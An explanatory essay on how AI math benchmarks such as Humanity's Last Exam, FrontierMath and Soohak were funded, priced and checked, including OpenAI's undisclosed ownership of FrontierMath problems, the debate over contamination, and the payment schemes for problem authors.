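The value of a place among roughly a thousand authors is hard to judge. An economist who contributed to the exam, writing in Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), calls themselves a "very minor contributor" and won no prize. The economist had thought the $500,000 incredibly generous, until Scale AI sold a 49% stake in itself. The authorship turned out to be worth more than expected. In *Humanity's Last Exam in Nature*, the same blogger describes being surprised to find the paper in *Nature*, having assumed it would never get beyond a working paper. The organisers had not kept all of their co-authors informed, but the blogger was not going to complain. Park, for his part, was pleased that sharing a paper with the combinatorialist Richard Stanley had brought his Erdős number down to 3. (The number counts the steps of co-authorship between a researcher and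 the mathematician Paul Erdős.)

There is also some evidence that people would contribute for authorship alone. After the release, the organisers reopened the site to late contributors, who could earn authorship but no prize money, and received thousands more submissions. The organisers reviewed each one themselves, used the accepted questions for a second private set, and judged them to be about as hard and as good as the originals. This doesn't prove that the prizes were unnecessary, because the exam was famous by then and authorship was more attractive than it had been in September 2024. The prizes may well have helped to make it famous.

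### Paying people to find errors

In February 2025, a month after the release, the organisers announced a "bug bounty" to pay for the check that the reviewers had mostly skipped. The term comes from the software industry, where companies reward outsiders who report security flaws. Scale AI published the terms and closed the programme on 21 March.

The bounty covered major errors that affected the validity of a question or its answer, but not typos. If several people reported the same error, the first to report it had priority. Participants had to submit reports through a private form, and anyone who posted a question or an error publicly was disqualified. The organisers checked each report themselves and consulted the question's author where appropriate.

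The contest had stated its prizes exactly, but the bounty's terms gave no amounts. They did not guarantee a reward for any report, "regardless of severity or impact", and they let the organisers reduce or revoke a reward for any reason. A mathematician deciding whether to take part would have had to guess at almost every figure:

expected hourly return = (chance that the question is wrong × chance of being first to report it × reward) ÷ hours needed to check it

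If a question has a 10% chance of containing an error, and someone who spends two hours checking it has a 50% chance of being the first to report any error, a hypothetical $200 reward works out to an expected $5 an hour. The return could be much higher for someone who already suspected a particular question or could quickly spot mistakes in their own field. A bounty like this is therefore likely to expose conspicuous errors in popular subjects first. It gives hardly anyone a reason to work through a long solution that is probably correct, and confirming that it is correct earns nothing.

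On 3 April 2025 the organisers announced the final set of 2,500 questions. They had removed every question that participants had correctly reported as faulty, along with questions that were too easy to look up. To find the latter, they searched for questions that a model got wrong on its own but right with a search tool, then checked them by hand. Replacements from a reserve pool filled some of the gaps, so they must have removed more than the 200 questions by which the total fell. Scale AI's summary does not separate the faulty questions from the searchable ones. Later that year FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

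## December 2024 to 2025: contributors learn that OpenAI owns FrontierMath problems

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath on 8 November 2024, it did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and owned its problems. Epoch AI had the contributors sign non-disclosure agreements, but many did not know that an AI developer would receive most of the problems and their solutions.

### How the funding became public

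On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced a new model, o3. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, the company said the model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, against about 2% for most rivals. A few hours before the announcement, Epoch AI had added a sentence to the FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The sentence did not mention ownership or access. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* pointed out that OpenAI's involvement became public only when the company announced its record.

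In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained on LessWrong that contributors had not known about the connection to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said OpenAI's contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He acknowledged that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, but said it had not seen a separate holdout set.

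Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch AI was still developing the holdout set and had not yet verified the 25% score, though Glazer personally thought the score was "legit". Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* quotes Glazer as promising an "airtight" test in which OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure to the holdout problems". Under the weaker terms that Epoch AI published a few days later, OpenAI would receive the statements of the held-out problems but not the solutions.

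### What OpenAI owns and what it can see

Epoch AI described the terms for the 300 problems that OpenAI had commissioned as follows:

- OpenAI owns all 300 problems.
- OpenAI has all the statements, and all the solutions except for a holdout set of 50.
- Epoch AI may test any developer's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch AI may not share the questions and answers with anyone else unless OpenAI agrees in writing.

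The last condition stops other developers from practising on the problems, which OpenAI can do. It also means Epoch AI needs OpenAI's permission to publish old problems, even ones that every leading model can now solve.

OpenAI then commissioned a set of harder problems, which became Tier 4. Epoch AI kept back more of this set, as Epoch AI explained when it published its results for GPT-5.4:

| Part of FrontierMath | Unpublished problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
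|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

Epoch AI therefore withholds 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3, slightly more than the 50 it had announced, and 20 complete problems in Tier 4.

These numbers predate the June 2026 revision. The page for the revised version, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has "exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark". Besiroglu and colleagues have also added a conflict-of-interest statement to their launch announcement. It confirms that OpenAI "fully owns" the 300 problems and that Epoch AI chose the 50 withheld solutions at random, but it still has the placeholder "XX-XX-25" for the date of the version containing them.

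### What Epoch AI told contributors

Epoch AI had told some contributors, but not all, that an AI lab was funding the work, and it had not named the lab. Besiroglu first said that the contract barred Epoch AI from revealing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data. The later clarification put more of the blame on Epoch AI. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, had asked for it before the November launch, and had received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the agreement had never stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring their work.

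Carina Hong, a mathematics PhD student at Stanford, wrote on X that six significant contributors had told her they were unaware of OpenAI's exclusive access, and that most of them were not sure they would have taken part if they had known. These six may not be typical of the more than 60 contributors, but Epoch AI agreed that many had not known the details.

Contributors also wanted to know whether OpenAI could train its models on their problems. According to Besiroglu, Epoch AI had a "verbal agreement" with OpenAI that ruled this out. The clarification covers ownership, access and publication, but does not mention training. Fortune asked OpenAI whether it had nevertheless used its access in training o3, and had no answer when it published its article on 21 January. Nat McAleese of OpenAI then wrote on X that the company had not used FrontierMath data "to guide the development of o1 or o3,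 at all". This denial covers more than training, since a company can also guide development by testing successive versions of a model, but it applies only to o1 and o3.

In the LessWrong discussion, several people urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept its promise, and developers sometimes train on data without noticing. Another participant replied that breaking a written contract would at least carry more legal risk if a whistleblower came forward.

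### What a developer can do with the problems

Training on the problems and their solutions is the most obvious misuse and the easiest for a holdout set to detect. A developer could also write similar problems and train on those. Close variations on particular shared problems would mostly raise the model's score on those problems, which a holdout set could also reveal. But the developer might instead use the shared problems as a guide to the topics, style and kinds of answer. The model's scores on the shared and held-out problems would then rise together, because similar people wrote both sets under the same rules. Some of that improvement would be real mathematical ability, though the score would probably exaggerate how well the model does at other kinds of mathematics.

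The shared problems are useful even without any training on them, because a developer can use them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions on 180 problems, and each version has a 25% chance of solving each problem. The highest score will be about 30% on average. On new problems that version would fall back to 25%, but a five-point drop would be impossible to distinguish from chance with only 50 held-out problems. If some versions really are better, picking them benefits the developer and raises the held-out score too. One commenter on LessWrong considered this use more valuable than a published score for each finished model, since a company can test small experimental models as often as it likes.

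Developers can tune the test set-up in the same way, by using the shared problems to try different instructions, tools, time limits and ways of combining several attempts. Whatever works on those problems will usually work on the held-out ones too. To find out how much of a score depends on the set-up, someone else has to test the model in a different set-up.

Finally, a developer that has the answers can measure and announce its own score, as OpenAI did with o3. It chooses the version, the set-up and the date, and a holdout set protects against this only if an independent organisation runs the test. Epoch AI has used an intermediate arrangement for 16 runs of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, in which OpenAI ran the model and Epoch AI marked the answers. This prevents the developer from marking generously but still lets it choose the set-up.

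The choice of which figures to publish also affects comparisons with competitors. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, tracked changes to the announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra's Tier 4 score stayed at 97.6%, but the score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Tier 4 now has 41 unpublished problems, so these figures correspond to 40 solved problems for Astra and to 36, 32 and 34 for Fable 5.1. Astra's lead therefore grew from four problems to eight, then shrank to six. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version, set-up and run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of the performance available to users.

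Google's test of a research system in 2026 avoided most of these issues. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how Epoch AI's staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers themselves, while the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. Google paid for the evaluation but did not get the problems. The system solved 23 of 48, a record at the time, so a developer evidently did not need OpenAI's kind of access to take the lead. However, the score is not directly comparable with those from Epoch AI's standard tests, because the system had no limit on computation.

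### Why withholding only the solutions is a partial safeguard

The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the 50-problem holdout set an illusion. He argued that OpenAI could find mathematicians to solve the problems, just as Epoch AI can, or even pay the original authors for their solutions. He compared the company to a rich student who gets the exam questions in advance and has plenty of help preparing the answers, so it hardly matters that a few questions came without solutions.

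The cost would not deter a large AI company. At $100 an hour and 20 hours per problem, a specialist would charge $100,000 to solve all 50. OpenAI could also run its own models many times on each statement and treat the most common answer as correct, which would be cheaper but less reliable on the problems hardest for models.

Romer's argument is strongest against a company determined to cheat. Withholding the solutions is more useful against carelessness, because OpenAI can't accidentally train a model on solutions it doesn't have. It also can't use a problem to rank versions of a model without an answer to mark them against. To get the answers, it would have to start a project to solve the problems, and several people would know about it. However, the problem statements alone are enough for writing similar problems or preparing a model for particular topics.

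The 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI keeps entirely to itself are better protected, at least until their first use. To test an OpenAI model on them, Epoch AI has to send the statements to OpenAI's servers. It tested GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by entering the problems into the ChatGPT website by hand. OpenAI offers some customers privacy options, and there is no evidence that it collected the problems, but each test makes a leak possible. Anyone can download the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, so Epoch AI could test it without sending the problems to DeepSeek. It ran the model on another company's servers "for data security", according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

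### Two scores for o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. On 18 April Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath score for the model, about 10%, which was well under half of what OpenAI had announced in December. Epoch AI, which had not been involved in OpenAI's test, suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful set-up or more computation for each problem, or that the results might have differed because the tests used different problems. OpenAI had used a version of FrontierMath with 180 problems, and Epoch AI a later one with 290.

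The choice of problems can't explain the whole difference. A score of 10% on 290 problems means o3 solved about 29. Even if all 29 had been among OpenAI's 180, o3 would have scored only 16% on that set.

There is better evidence for the other explanations. In December Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said that the figure of over 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which means the model did an unusual amount of computation on each problem. OpenAI's announcement had also included a second score of 10% or less, which is consistent with Epoch AI's result. The released model was also different. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, had tested o3 before its release and said that every released version was smaller than the one it tested, according to BusinessGhana. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the public model for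 speed and practical use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the released o3 also did significantly worse than the December preview on ARC Prize's test.

OpenAI's figure may well have been accurate for the model and settings it used, but people who later bought access to o3 could not get the same performance. Epoch AI's lower result is also mild evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. A model that had memorised the answers could repeat them without much computation, and the public version would probably have memorised some of them too.

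Glazer had thought OpenAI had "no incentive to lie" about its internal results. Romer replied that in a race to dominate a market, a false claim only has to mislead people until the company is safely ahead. The April results don't show that OpenAI lied, but they support Romer's point about timing. The 25% score had gone unchecked for four months, and newer OpenAI models had overtaken o3 by the time Epoch AI published its result. Romer had also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently. Epoch AI did assess the public model, but this could not show what the December version would have scored on problems OpenAI had never seen.

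### Scores on shared and held-out problems

For later models, Epoch AI has published separate results for the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI has and those it doesn't. GPT-5 Pro's figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and GPT-5.2 Pro's from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The table also includes GPT-5.4 Pro's results for comparison.

| Model | Solved, of 28 shared problems | Solved, of 20 held-out problems |
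|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

All three models did worse on the shared problems, whereas training on the answers would have made them do better. Epoch AI concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting" for GPT-5.2 Pro, and the results in the table make large-scale memorisation very unlikely.

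The results are weaker evidence against a small advantage. If the shared and held-out problems were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems may be easier. The shared problems may also have had more wrong reference answers, since the June 2026 revision corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. In either case, OpenAI's access could have added a few correct answers on the shared problems without closing the gap.

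A comparison with other developers' models would help show whether access gave OpenAI's models an advantage. Suppose a Google model solved 30% of the shared problems and 50% of the held-out ones, while an OpenAI model solved 40% and 50%. The Google model's scores would suggest that the shared problems are harder, and the OpenAI model's smaller gap would then suggest an advantage from access. Epoch AI did not give this breakdown for any rival model when it published the results in the table. A model that gave the old, wrong reference answer to a faulty problem would also be under suspicion, unless a solver might easily make the same mistake independently.

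OpenAI has the statements of all the problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to some of them. GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten percentage points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, as would be expected if access to the solutions helped. With 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant, so a real advantage of five or ten points could easily go undetected. Even a gap of zero would not rule out preparation that helped with both groups.

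### Did the benchmark need OpenAI's money?

Epoch AI's main defence of the arrangement is that a benchmark of this size and quality needs substantial resources. It had approached several potential funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI, which also contributed technical expertise. The agreement left Epoch AI free to publish results that OpenAI might not like, and it used this freedom when it published its o3 score. Researchers and the public got regular, comparable scores for models from many developers.

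It is harder to say whether FrontierMath would have existed without OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $4.1 million in general support in April 2024. That is many times the total fees for problem writers at the advertised prices, though Epoch AI also had to pay for salaries and other research. It seems possible that Epoch AI could have made a smaller version, or made it more slowly, without an AI developer's money. In March 2025 Coefficient Giving gave another $70,000 specifically to improve FrontierMath.

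A developer can also pay for testing without owning the problems. In 2025 xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate its Grok 4 model. Epoch AI did not sign a non-disclosure agreement, and it published a Tier 4 score of 2%. Technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems in that run. But such fees come only after a benchmark exists, so they would not have paid the first contributors.

The case against Epoch AI is that contributors could not agree to terms they did not know about. A mathematician worried about the risks of AI might gladly help an independent institute warn the public about new capabilities, but refuse to give a developer a private set of problems for improving its models. Others might not have minded OpenAI's ownership. Epoch AI could have found out by asking them. By its own account, the agreement allowed it to say that an AI company was the sponsor, so its need for OpenAI's money doesn't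 excuse its failure to tell contributors that.

Contributors might also have asked for more than $300 or $1,000 if they had known that OpenAI would own their problems, since people often accept less from a nonprofit than from a company. Any who accepted a lower fee because they thought they were helping a nonprofit may have subsidised OpenAI. Epoch AI now says that it aims to charge its partners at least as much as industry consultants would, so that it doesn't subsidise them by accident.

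Epoch AI promised in its clarification to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. It now lists its larger paid projects publicly, including two more for OpenAI in 2026: an audit of FrontierMath's data, and a verifier for a separate collection of unsolved problems.

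## 2025: prices rise with difficulty in FrontierMath Tier 4 and Soohak

Epoch AI was already recruiting authors for Tier 4, the next part of FrontierMath, when contributors learned that OpenAI owned the first part. Tier 4 was to have 50 research-level problems, each hard enough to keep a specialist busy for weeks, and very few people could write one.

Many of those people were not tempted. *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (Asok, 2025) reports that Epoch AI's first messages offered money for a particular type of problem. Mathematicians who had never heard of Epoch AI often dismissed the offer as not credible, and others had no interest in the money.

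### $7,500 for a problem that o4-mini could not solve

Epoch AI had advertised $300 to $1,000 a problem for the earlier tiers. For Tier 4, contributors would receive $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* (June 2025). Someone who spent 20 hours on a $1,000 problem earned $50 an hour. At $7,500, the same person could spend 150 hours, nearly four working weeks, at the same hourly rate. If all 50 problems earned the reward, they cost $375,000 in total, whereas 300 problems at the old top price would have cost $300,000.

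Other accounts of the project mention a much smaller sum than $7,500. The Financial Times reported in *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* (2025) that Yang-Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences flew home from Epoch AI's Tier 4 meeting "$1,500 richer" after devising a problem the AI couldn't solve. But Asok reports that everyone at the meeting received a $1,500 stipend, along with travel and lodging, so He's $1,500 was probably the stipend. Any reward for the problem itself may have come later. Neither account confirms the $7,500 or rules it out. The o4-mini condition can't have applied to the earliest offers, since the model came out only in April 2025.

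### Two days in Berkeley

Epoch AI held the meeting in Berkeley on 17 and 18 May 2025 to speed up the work. About thirty mathematicians attended, most of them from California. Some first had to interview with Glazer and submit a prospective problem. The event's website, Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, lists a judge for each of five fields: Sergei Gukov for topology, Paata Ivanisvili for analysis, Ken Ono for number theory, Igor Pak for combinatorics and Ravi Vakil for algebraic geometry. This time Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding and access in advance, on the same website.

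Epoch AI expected participants to arrive with a problem that tested a technique from their own research, then work with colleagues in the same field to strengthen each other's problems. The $7,500 reward went to the person who had come up with the problem, so without the stipend, colleagues' help would have been unpaid. Everyone received the stipend for the weekend, whether or not their own problem succeeded. This also reduced the risk that an author would spend weeks on a problem and earn nothing because o4-mini solved it.

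The judges were to award a prize for the best problem, based on its originality, the depth of its solution and how long they expected it to resist AI. Only the last criterion resembles a model filter, and it concerns future models rather than an available one. They were to assess problems written earlier in the project as well as those from the weekend. If the 50 problems were divided evenly, each judge had ten to assess in two days. That is enough time to form an opinion of a problem's interest and difficulty, but not to check solutions that might take an expert weeks to find.

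The rules for a Tier 4 problem were close to those for the earlier tiers. If finding the answer took heavy computation, the author had to supply scripts that ran in less than an hour in total on ordinary hardware. One geometer found it quite difficult to write an interesting problem within these limits. Asok says that participants were mostly trying to write suitable problems rather than research problems, because in research one often doesn't know whether a question has an answer.

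### Testing problems on the spot

Few participants knew beforehand what a model would find hard, so they spent most of the first day testing the problems they had brought. The models displayed their reasoning as they worked, which was more informative than a pass or fail result. Sometimes a model reached the right answer by solving a much simpler, related problem. The problem's author could see this shortcut and revise the problem to rule it out. A contributor to Humanity's Last Exam might not have been able to do so, having seen only whether the models failed.

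The tests also revealed ways to make a model fail without making the mathematics any deeper. In algebraic geometry, much the same question can often be stated in terms of shapes or the algebra that describes them. Specialists move easily between the two, but the models could respond differently to the two versions. An author paid for a model's failure would have a reason to choose whichever wording made the model fail. Participants also found that models could not draw and manipulate simple pictures such as knot diagrams, so a problem that required this would be hard for a model even if a topologist considered it routine.

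Epoch AI repeatedly told participants to write problems that even future models would find difficult. It assumed that if a model seemed close to a solution, its successors would get there. Ono, who also worked for Epoch AI as a freelance consultant, brought what he considered a good PhD-level problem, one that experts would recognise as an open question in number theory. He watched o4-mini look up the literature, try a simpler version and then solve the original correctly, all in about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten problems that the model failed to solve, which at $7,500 each would have earned their authors $75,000.

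The testing seemed inconsistent with the secrecy rules. According to Scientific American, the non-disclosure agreement allowed participants to communicate only through the messaging app Signal, in case a language model scanned their email and learned the problems. But typing a draft into o4-mini would normally send it to OpenAI. Some of the 20 problems that Epoch AI later withheld from the company may therefore have passed through its servers as drafts, unless Epoch AI had made special arrangements.

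Tier 4 was still difficult later in 2025. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro and two rival systems, the number of problems that any model had solved rose to nine out of 48. Later corrections to Tier 4 showed that the higher price did not guarantee that a problem's reference answer was correct.

### Paying people to solve the problems

Two months before the Berkeley meeting, Epoch AI had paid mathematicians to solve FrontierMath problems, to compare people with AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*, held on 30 March 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, offered each participant a guaranteed $150 and a share of $10,000 in prizes. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts took part, in eight teams of four or five. They had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems, and could search the internet and write code but not use generative AI.

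The average team solved 19% of the problems, and o4-mini solved 22%, or five of the 23. Between them, the teams solved 35%, including all five that the model solved. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 for the top three teams, a total of only $2,200. If each member of a winning team received the prize listed for that team, the total would be between $8,800 and $11,000, in line with the advertised sum.

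These results are hard to turn into a human score for the whole benchmark. No team had an expert in each of the four advanced fields, so 19% is probably too low. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it is too generous, since that gives people eight attempts and the model only one. The contest also had a larger share of Tier 3 problems than FrontierMath does. Adjusting for this raises the two human figures to about 30% and 52%, but the same adjustment would give o4-mini 37%, well above the 19% it actually scored on the full benchmark. Epoch AI had doubts about the adjustment but settled on a human baseline between 30% and 50%.

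The contest independently confirmed some of the reference answers, although it was not designed to find errors. Teams that had never seen the solutions reached the reference answers to eight problems, which is good evidence that those answers were right. The prizes and guaranteed payments came to roughly $14,000 to $16,000, or nearly $2,000 for each confirmed answer. Epoch AI had advertised at most $1,000 for writing a problem. No team reproduced the answers to the other 15, whether because the problems were too hard, time ran out or the reference answers were wrong.

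The organisers of Soohak later ran a similar test with 25 people and paid each of them $340. Participants had the same four and a half hours, but their 79 problems were a mix of easier and harder ones. The five teams together solved about half. The team of researchers with PhDs did worse than the best undergraduate teams, which had competed in olympiads. Son and colleagues attribute this to the time limit, which favoured quick solutions, and to the range of subjects, which made narrow expertise less useful. A contest of this length is evidently too short to check research-level answers.

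### Soohak's price list

In August 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT began a competition among teams building AI models for the country. It needed a test that the competitors could not have seen, and needed it quickly because the results would help decide which teams were eliminated. The government provided about $550,000, and the organisers had until December to recruit authors, collect and review problems, and run the first tests.

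They recruited under the name Nova-Math and accepted submissions from 1 September to 10 November. Nova-Math's *A New Frontier-Level Math Benchmark* advertised four prices:

| Tier | What the organisers wanted | Price per accepted problem |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | A school-contest problem with a short solution | $36 |
| Medium | A national-olympiad problem with one key idea | $72 |
| Hard | A problem comparable to the hardest at the International Mathematical Olympiad | $326 |
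| Challenge | A research problem beyond current AI, which only a few specialists could solve | $3,623 |

The odd amounts are probably conversions from Korean won. At 1,380 won to the dollar, they correspond to 50,000, 100,000, 450,000 and 5 million won.

Epoch AI's advertisement for the first FrontierMath authors had offered about 3.3 times as much for the hardest problems as for the easiest. At Nova-Math the ratio was 100. An author who spent a full 40-hour week on a Challenge problem would still earn about $90 an hour at the top price. To earn as much from Easy problems, an author would have to finish one every 24 minutes and have them all accepted.

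The organisers set aside $260,000 for contributors and capped each person's earnings at $20,000, enough for five Challenge problems at the full price. They paid until they had filled the quota for each part of the collection. Contributors signed the confidentiality agreement and transferred their rights only after a problem had passed all the checks, and they were paid only after that. Anyone who objected to the terms had therefore already done all the work, and had to accept them or forgo the payment.

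Son and colleagues built Soohak's Refusal set from submissions that had failed quality control, so the rule about deleting rejected material evidently had an exception. The set's 99 problems have contradictions, missing assumptions or no unique answer, and a model gets credit only for identifying the flaw. Son and colleagues don't say whether the people who wrote these problems were paid.

### Three model filters

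The organisers sorted problems with three filters, each using stronger models than the last. A problem entered the collection only if small models such as Qwen3-8B failed to solve it. The second filter used mid-sized models such as gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-32B, and the third used the panel of large models such as DeepSeek-R1. Problems that passed the third filter went into the 340-problem Challenge set, and the rest of the collection went into Soohak-Mini, the easier companion set of 702 problems. Son and colleagues don't explain how the four advertised prices corresponded to these filters.

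All the models they name can be downloaded, so an organiser can run them on its own computers without sending drafts to an AI company. Relying on them also made the top filter weaker than the advertisement suggested. Nova-Math had asked for Challenge problems that current AI could not solve, but GPT-5 later averaged 26% on the Challenge set and Gemini-3-Pro 30%. The organisers could have used the best commercial models as a filter, but they preferred to keep the collection large.

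The organisers treated the academic levels in their descriptions as guidance and the model results as a strict rule. They later had GPT-5 classify the Challenge set, and it labelled 77 problems as olympiad-style and 69 as undergraduate-level, together 43% of a set that Nova-Math had described as graduate research. These problems may still be hard, since the labels reflect style and required background, but contributors did not need research-level mathematics to get into the most valuable category.

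This kind of pricing can reward mistakes. Suppose someone writes a Medium problem, worth $72, and makes an error in the final line of the solution. The models all find the correct answer, the software marks them all wrong, and the problem appears to qualify for a price fifty times higher. To guard against this, Soohak let only selected academics and a few olympiad medallists submit to the Challenge set, and the two reviewers compared the models' solutions with the author's. Their 87 corrections suggest that this comparison was necessary.

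Reviewers excluded a disputed problem if its author did not reply to them, so nobody could get paid by ignoring a query. But checking solutions against the models' answers works best on easy problems. When a problem is so hard that the models produce several unconvincing answers, reviewers have nothing useful to compare with the author's solution.

### Most Challenge problems did not earn the top price

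The organisers bought 112 of the 340 Challenge problems in bulk from ScienceBench, a platform for collecting hard mathematics questions. The other 228 came through their own submission system. At $3,623 each, those 228 would have cost about $826,000, more than three times the money set aside for contributors and well over the project's entire government funding.

Even if none of the $260,000 went to Soohak-Mini, the 228 problems averaged no more than about $1,140 each, roughly what Epoch AI had offered for its hardest questions in the first three tiers. The money could have covered at most 71 problems at the top price.

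Son and colleagues do not say how many problems earned each price, or how much of the $260,000 they spent. Several things could explain the gap. Some contributors may have taken authorship instead of money, which the rules allowed. Others may have had problems accepted after the paid quota was full, or the organisers may have paid less for some problems that passed the top filter. The individual cap probably explains little of it, because the five highest earners received $68,000 between them, $32,000 less than the cap would have allowed.

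The bulk purchase has no published price either. If it was paid for from the same government funding, at most $290,000 was left for it after the contributors' pool, or about $2,600 a problem. The price must have been lower, since the project also had to pay for professional translation and other work.

No one who responded to the public advertisement earned the top price, which was for a Challenge problem. The organisers found 72 of their 86 successful contributors by approaching them directly, and only 14 through the website. The three highest earners among those 14 received $1,703 in total, which is less than half the price of one Challenge problem and almost exactly the price of five Hard problems and one Medium.

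### Who wrote the most and who earned the most

The five most prolific invited contributors were all students, and together they submitted 434 problems. Most of these passed only the weakest filter and went into Soohak-Mini. If nearly all were accepted, the five students wrote more than half of that set. At the Easy price, 434 problems would earn about $15,600, or $3,100 per student. The organisers invited the students to their office to confirm that they had written the problems without AI.

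None of these students was among the five highest earners, who were mostly faculty members and whose problems mostly went into the Challenge set. Those five earned $68,000 in total, an average of $13,600 each, which is the price of fewer than four Challenge problems. As intended, a few hard problems earned much more than many easy ones. But the higher prices would not have persuaded many students to switch to Challenge problems, because the organisers chose who could submit them.

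The student-friendly end of the price list encouraged speed. For Soohak-Mini, a common method was to take an existing contest problem, keep the central trick and change the numbers or the setting. One example asks for f(1), where f is a polynomial satisfying two conditions for every x:

f(x + 1) = 2f(x) − 5x and f(f(x)) = 25x + 30

If f had degree two or more, the leading coefficients in the first equation would have to satisfy c = 2c, which is impossible unless c is zero. So f(x) = ax + b. Substituting this into the first equation gives a = 5 and b = 5, so f(1) = 10. The second equation then holds automatically and is useful only as a check. Problems like this are quick for an experienced author to write and for a model that has encountered the trick to solve.

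Contributors told Son and colleagues that models with more advanced mathematical knowledge than high-school contestants often solved even new variations written for those contestants. This strengthened the incentive to work from research papers instead.

Authors who did so had to keep changing their methods. One contributor recalled that on another project earlier in 2025, a single specialised paper could sometimes supply a hard, self-contained problem. As models became better at finding and using such papers, a Challenge problem increasingly had to combine ideas from several. Other authors relied on what they called "folklore-level reasoning", steps that a professional could work out from standard facts but nobody had written up as a theorem.

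Contributors found it much easier to write problems that the models failed when the relevant mathematics was missing from accessible papers, scattered across obscure ones or behind a paywall. A price that depends on models failing therefore rewards obscurity as well as depth. This may be acceptable if the aim is to find gaps in the models' knowledge, but it makes a low score weaker evidence of poor reasoning.

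The organisers don't say which tiers the banned contributors' AI-written problems were meant for. Contributors were probably most tempted to use AI in the lowest tier, where payments were small, the filter used weak models, and the only way to earn much was to submit many problems. A model stronger than those in the filter could write dozens of plausible problems in an afternoon.

### Problems that at least one model had solved

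Christian Stump of Ruhr University Bochum runs ScienceBench. Forty-nine mathematicians later compiled the Leipzig questions on the platform, according to the university's *Large Language Models Solve High-Level Math Problems* (2026). Nineteen people wrote the 112 problems that Soohak bought: ten professors, seven postdoctoral researchers and two PhD students.

At least one model had solved each of these problems. Reviewers then checked that the model's solution and the author's relied on the same main ideas. This is much stronger evidence of correctness than agreement between final answers, which could in principle match by luck. The two solutions could still share a mistake, but the comparison would probably reveal an isolated slip by the author.

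In the rest of the Challenge set, the filter kept only problems for which none of the large models in the panel had reached the author's answer. Soohak's organisers treated agreement between a model and an author as supporting evidence that the answer was correct, so the panel could not provide that evidence for any of these problems. Correctness therefore depended more on the author alone for problems that were harder for the models.

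Son and colleagues later ran eleven models on the finished Challenge set. At least one model solved 216 of the 340 problems, which suggests that most of those 216 reference answers are right. No model solved the other 124. If all the ScienceBench problems were among the 216, then none of these models confirmed the reference answers to 124 of the 228 filtered problems, or 54%. The organisers also had an outside group check a random sample of the collection for errors.

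Soohak showed drafts only to its two reviewers, while ScienceBench let authors read each other's problems, though not the solutions, and encouraged them to attempt the problems and leave comments. This improved several problems, but it also meant that many more people saw them before the test.

A benchmark made up of problems that some model can already solve may not last, because the strongest models may score well on it from the start. It also gives an advantage to whichever model confirmed the answers. But a buyer can still learn from a mixture of confirmed and unconfirmed problems. If a new model does well on the confirmed problems but gives the same unexpected answer as its rivals to an unconfirmed one, the reference answer is worth checking for a mistake.

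### $600 for a problem with variants

Another 2026 project with the same lead author paid much less than Soohak's top price for research-level mathematics. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes ExpertMath, which paid authors about $600 for a package of one main problem, up to two variants and solutions to all of them. The collection has 70 main problems, all by faculty members, and 122 variants, so the total cost was about $42,000, or $219 per problem counting variants.

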